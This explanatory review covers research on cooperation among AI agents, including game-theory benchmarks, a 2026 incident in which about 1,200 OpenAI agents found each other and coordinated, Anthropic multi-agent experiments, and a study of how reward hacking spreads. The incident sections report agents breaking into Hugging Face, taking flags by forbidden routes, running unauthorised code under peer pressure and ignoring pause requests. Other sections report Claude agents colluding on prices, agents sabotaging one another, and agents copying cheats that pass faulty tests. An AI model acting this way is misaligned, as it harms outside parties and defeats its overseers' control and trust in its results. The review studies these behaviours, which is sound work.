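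Theory-of-mind prompts have also had uncertain effects in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which a rejection led to a new offer, and both players got nothing if they hadn't agreed after five offers. The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, and told some to also think about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. Six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, played 2,700 games in total.

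The paper reports that theory-of-mind prompts, which told agents to consider what the other player wants, brought the agents closer to human norms, and that proposers and responders benefited from different versions. Moving closer to the norm didn't necessarily make agents more generous, because the norm for a greedy proposer was to claim at least 70% of the money. When Yadav and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for similarities between related games, the effects of the reasoning prompts mostly disappeared, but the effects of telling agents to be greedy, fair or selfless largely remained.

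### Making cooperation pay

A designer can also leave the agents selfish and change the rules so that cooperation is in their interest. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of doing this, using mostly newer models than GovSim, the donor game and the 2025 public goods study. They used four dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Red and Blue's game.
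- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each set a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both sellers start from the lower one, but the cheaper seller gains an extra $2 and the dearer one loses $2. Each seller wants to undercut the other, which drives both down to $2.
- In the public goods game, three players can each contribute to a pool that grows by half before they share it.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 points if they cooperate, but an investor whose partner keeps everything gets nothing.

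The researchers tested each dilemma as a single game and with four mechanisms:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% and can see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players change partners every round and can see what their new partners did before.
- With mediation, a player can hand its decision to a mediator that has published its rules.
- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

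In the last two, every agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and the agents then voted on the proposals. Suppose Red and Blue sign a contract under which a player that defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does, so neither has to trust the other. A mediator can achieve much the same by cooperating for both players if both delegate, and defecting for a player that delegates alone.

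Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation among perfectly rational, selfish players if repeated games are likely enough to continue and players with reputations can see far enough into each other's past. Mutual defection is also possible under these conditions, so the proof doesn't predict what real agents will do.

The six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the much older GPT-4o. They played in every combination, with three repeats of each. The prompts told them to maximise their own points. The prompts also left out the names of the games, to make it harder for the agents to rely on remembered strategies. In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully.

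| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation (also earlier partners' records) | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
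| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In single games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B did so even without reasoning, so a model doesn't have to be a reasoning model to free-ride. The agents were told to maximise their own points in a game that would never be repeated, and defecting is the correct way to do that, so the result doesn't show that newer models are more selfish than those in the 2025 public goods study.

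Contracts and mediation worked best, possibly because they require the least theory of mind. Under a good contract, an agent can choose well without predicting what its partner will do. The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation, since they often considered trust or their influence on others under repetition and reputation, but hardly ever under mediation or contracts. However, proposing and voting also draw the agents' attention to the cooperative outcome before play begins. Testing non-binding proposals would show how much of the improvement comes from enforcement.

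Contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it could have earned from universal cooperation, because other agents were paying it. Claude averaged 0.56 and sometimes gave away too much. GPT-4o did worst under mediation, at 0.24. In some cases it recognised that delegating was its best option but still chose an action at random to "stay unpredictable".

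Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that scored well became more common. The average score rose to between 0.99 and 1.00 under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 in single games. Scores rose because weak players such as GPT-4o became rarer and the remaining models cooperated well with each other; no model learned during the simulation.

### When partners change

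The average score fell from 0.59 when agents kept the same partner to 0.32 when they changed partners every round, even though they could see what their new partners had done before. In the traveler's dilemma, cooperation almost disappeared. This matters because an agent that deals with many strangers will often have to rely on their records.

A record is harder to interpret than a shared history. If Blue defected in the last round, it may have been cheating or punishing a cheat. Red can tell which only if it also knows how Blue's previous partner had behaved. Adding that information lowered the average further, to 0.23, although it should have helped. By contrast, Claude 3.5's societies in the donor game cooperated less when the researchers shortened the chain of past donations from three steps to one. The two games present the information differently, and the CoopEval agents may have had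 trouble with longer records. In the prisoner's dilemma with reputation, they cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds.

The agents also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, although a shorter future gives a selfish player less reason to protect its reputation. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Agents that understood how reputation works would do the opposite in both cases. Their 80 to 100% defection rate against partners that had just defected is easier to justify, but it means that one defection can spread through a group, because each agent that punishes a defector gets a bad record too.

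## Cooperation that agents were not told to undertake

In almost all the experiments so far, researchers put agents in a group and told them what the group was for. Nobody told Alpha to take the lead in the bomb game, but the prompt described the agents as a team. The strongest evidence that agents can cooperate without being prompted to comes from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work alone found a way to reach each other and began working together.

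### Agents that found each other

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It gave each of tens of thousands of agents a program with a known flaw, which the agent had to use to retrieve a secret text called a flag. OpenAI told the agents that any other method would count as a failure. But many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no access to the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

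One agent with an impossible task found it could leave short texts on an internal service that all the agents used, and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted over 1,000 messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents also helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

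The agents answered each other's questions and shared tools and results. When the agent that had started the board was running out of budget, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget. The newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Agents also invented personal mailboxes, requests to "hold" an action, and vetoes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

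The collaborating agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. But METR did not see agents leave the shared work to others to focus on their own tasks, as a free-rider like o1-mini in the public goods game might have done.

No person had told these agents to cooperate, and one noted in its reasoning that its task didn't include helping others. Once they reached the board, however, they received many requests and assignments, which they may have treated as instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it doubted that it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The cooperation therefore began without a prompt, but prompts from other agents helped it grow. These prompts didn't persuade every agent, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't."

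### Giving up a run for the group

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk its own task. For example, the agents were trying to find out what the scoring program did, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. An agent could arrange for a report to reach the board after it stopped, but it would gain nothing from the report, and a mistake could spoil its score. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this soon after one of them suggested it.

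METR describes other agents that hesitated. One had a very large budget left and worried that stopping early would lose it the chance of passing. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter argued that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others, and the agent decided to keep its promise. METR couldn't determine how the first experiment went or confirm that the second took place. A third agent agreed to a test that might crash it, and its record ends right after the test. The agent that had suggested the reports cancelled its own report minutes before submitting it, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

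The two reluctant agents had already obtained the flag by a forbidden route and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. They therefore thought they had little to lose by ending their runs, so a slight inclination to help, or to obey, is enough to explain their choice. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found the flag, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they didn't know that, so it doesn't change what their choice shows about their motives.

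*Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* argues that such choices make sense even for a self-interested agent. A reader of the essay objected that these agents couldn't commit in advance and had no reason to expect further rounds in which others might reciprocate. The objection is right about an agent that still has a chance of passing, but weaker for one that thinks it has none.

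To find these cases, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR found its work unreliable and warns that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated or presented their motives too charitably.

### What is known about the cause

OpenAI usually trains its agents alone, but some training tasks let them delegate work to other agents and exchange messages. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication generalised from this training. Often an agent left a note for itself, another agent found it, and the two realised that they could communicate. Such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but cheating also became more common during the run, so the timing alone doesn't show that multi-agent training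 was the cause. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

Giving up a score is harder to explain, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests that OpenAI rewarded agents for their group's results. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point so that its teammates gain 3. This lowers its reward by 1 if training counts only its own score, but raises it by 2 if training counts the group's total. OpenAI mentions multi-agent training in its account but doesn't say how it shared out the reward.

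The sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University gives three possible causes in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). They are group reward, a trained agreeableness that would make agents give in to pressure, and the many examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice in human writing. Pressure fits the two reluctant agents well, but it doesn't explain the ones that volunteered as soon as they heard of the idea.

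Prompts may still matter despite the incident. In later tests on the same kind of task, OpenAI found that a model's propensity to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt. That figure covers only break-ins, and agents might still have helped each other in harmless ways.

### Claude agents with shared and conflicting goals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments that varied the models and conditions, which allows comparisons that a single incident does not. In one experiment, three to eight Claude agents sold goods that cost them all the same. Each aimed to maximise its own profit, and nobody had told them to collude. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct way to communicate, they still matched each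 other's prices to the penny through a public list. But an agent can match a price it sees without considering why the other seller chose it.

Another experiment gave better evidence about theory of mind. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled.

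Agents that made peace recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers other agents' mental models. In some runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest, and the losers gave up their original assignments. One agent looked for criteria that would favour its own version but seem neutral to the others, which is hard to do without considering how they would see the proposal.

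But the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways, and a greater willingness to compromise could also produce more truces. Telling the agents at the start that each had received different instructions would help separate these explanations. If the older models fight because they misread each other's goals, they should then fight less.

When agents were told to work together, the results depended heavily on the model and the task. In a search for software flaws, 45 agents with identical prompts shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. They also built their own tools and specialised without being asked to. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. These totals overstate the benefit of cooperation, because the separate agents were confined to assigned areas, and about half of the group's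 finds were outside them. Within those areas, both approaches found about the same number of flaws per token.

In a second project, up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Telling them which teams to form, or appointing a chief executive, made little difference. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes, then abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

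Groups also failed when the facts they shared pointed to the wrong choice and the decisive facts were private. In that situation, an agent has to notice that the others don't know what it knows, as Red had to notice about Blue and the key. Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models were right only 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance with two options, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Anthropic concludes that its models understand in the abstract that a consensus can be wrong, but tend not to act on this unless prompted.

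Agents that serve different people seem to have particular trouble cooperating. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings, with tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In every setting, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results in the shared-budget task.

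### Regard for other models

Agents might also help each other because they treat other models as beings whose welfare matters. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) looked for signs of this in five models (Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3) across seven settings. Claude showed the most, followed by Kimi. Claude was the most likely to support an agent that expressed distress while working under it. When it designed experiments on other models, it was also the most likely to include protections, such as a way for the model being tested to leave the conversation.

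Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models in their own family than for other models. This preference is unlikely to be the main reason the agents cooperated in July, because they ran on OpenAI models and GPT-5.5 did not show it. However, the research model may have behaved differently from GPT-5.5. Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether regard for other models' welfare drove the cooperation.

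The paper also stresses that it measured only apparent regard. Claude helped more when the other agent expressed more distress and when helping required less sacrifice. A model that responds to words of distress, as it has learned to do with people, would show the same pattern without working out what the other agent wants. A better test would have an agent say that it is fine while its situation shows that it needs help.

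### Copying a teammate

Agents can also come to act alike by copying each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could report the fault, submit correct code and fail, or break the instructions by writing code that cheated to pass. Copying a cheat shows that behaviour can spread without an instruction, even when the instructions forbid it, but it isn't cooperation because each agent cheats to get its own pass.

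GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The result varied greatly between models. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

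Vaid then varied the record's description of the cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so agents seem to have treated acceptance partly as permission. Most agents still copied the cheat, probably because it also showed them a method that worked. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

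In one comparison, all 84 agents copied a cheat when it appeared in the record as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. Since most agents copied the cheat even without a teammate's example, the copying can't depend mainly on reasoning about another agent's beliefs.

Copying probably contributed to the July incident. Over 90% of the agents on the board when the attack on Hugging Face took off joined in, and one gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. But copying can't explain the first request for help on the new board, because there was nothing on that board to copy yet.

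### Telling the explanations apart

The agents had different tasks, but a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all, and this shared goal explains much of what they did in July. METR's investigators had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and only 21 showed an interest in helping peers, returning favours or strengthening the group. But some agents did help with tasks unrelated to their own.

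Similar training may explain why coordination was so easy. METR notes that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents that could talk to each other during a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

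The transcripts also show signs of belief reasoning. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag, a warning useful only to an agent that hasn't yet seen the flag. When one agent's test messages misled the others, it noticed and hurried to correct the misunderstanding. One agent considered keeping a method to itself for a while because it expected the others to rush in and get the weakness fixed. But an agent with a risky plan gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and then took their silence as consent, though they had probably not read the message.

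Belief reasoning can combine with the other explanations. A shared goal gives an agent a reason to help, while belief reasoning lets it work out what help another agent needs. An experiment could separate their effects by changing one thing at a time. For example, Red could post a note on a board giving the key's location, then move the key and correct the note.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is right |
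|---|---|---|
| Belief reasoning | Whether Blue read the note before or after the correction | Red alerts Blue only if Blue read the old version |
| Shared goal | Whether Red benefits if Blue finds the key | Red stops helping when it doesn't benefit |
| Similar training | Whether Blue runs on the same model as Red | Coordination gets worse with a different model |
| Imitation | Whether Red has seen other agents send alerts | Red rarely sends alerts without an example, and copies useless ones too |

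In the first test, Red should see a log of when Blue opened the note, and nobody should ask Red what Blue believes. An agent that always tries to help but doesn't track beliefs would send the alert in both cases.

This experiment would not show whether group reward taught the July agents to give up their own scores. To test that, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for its own results and the other for the group's, and then give both a chance to help strangers when doing so would lower their own scores. The agents should believe that they can still pass, so that helping is a sacrifice.
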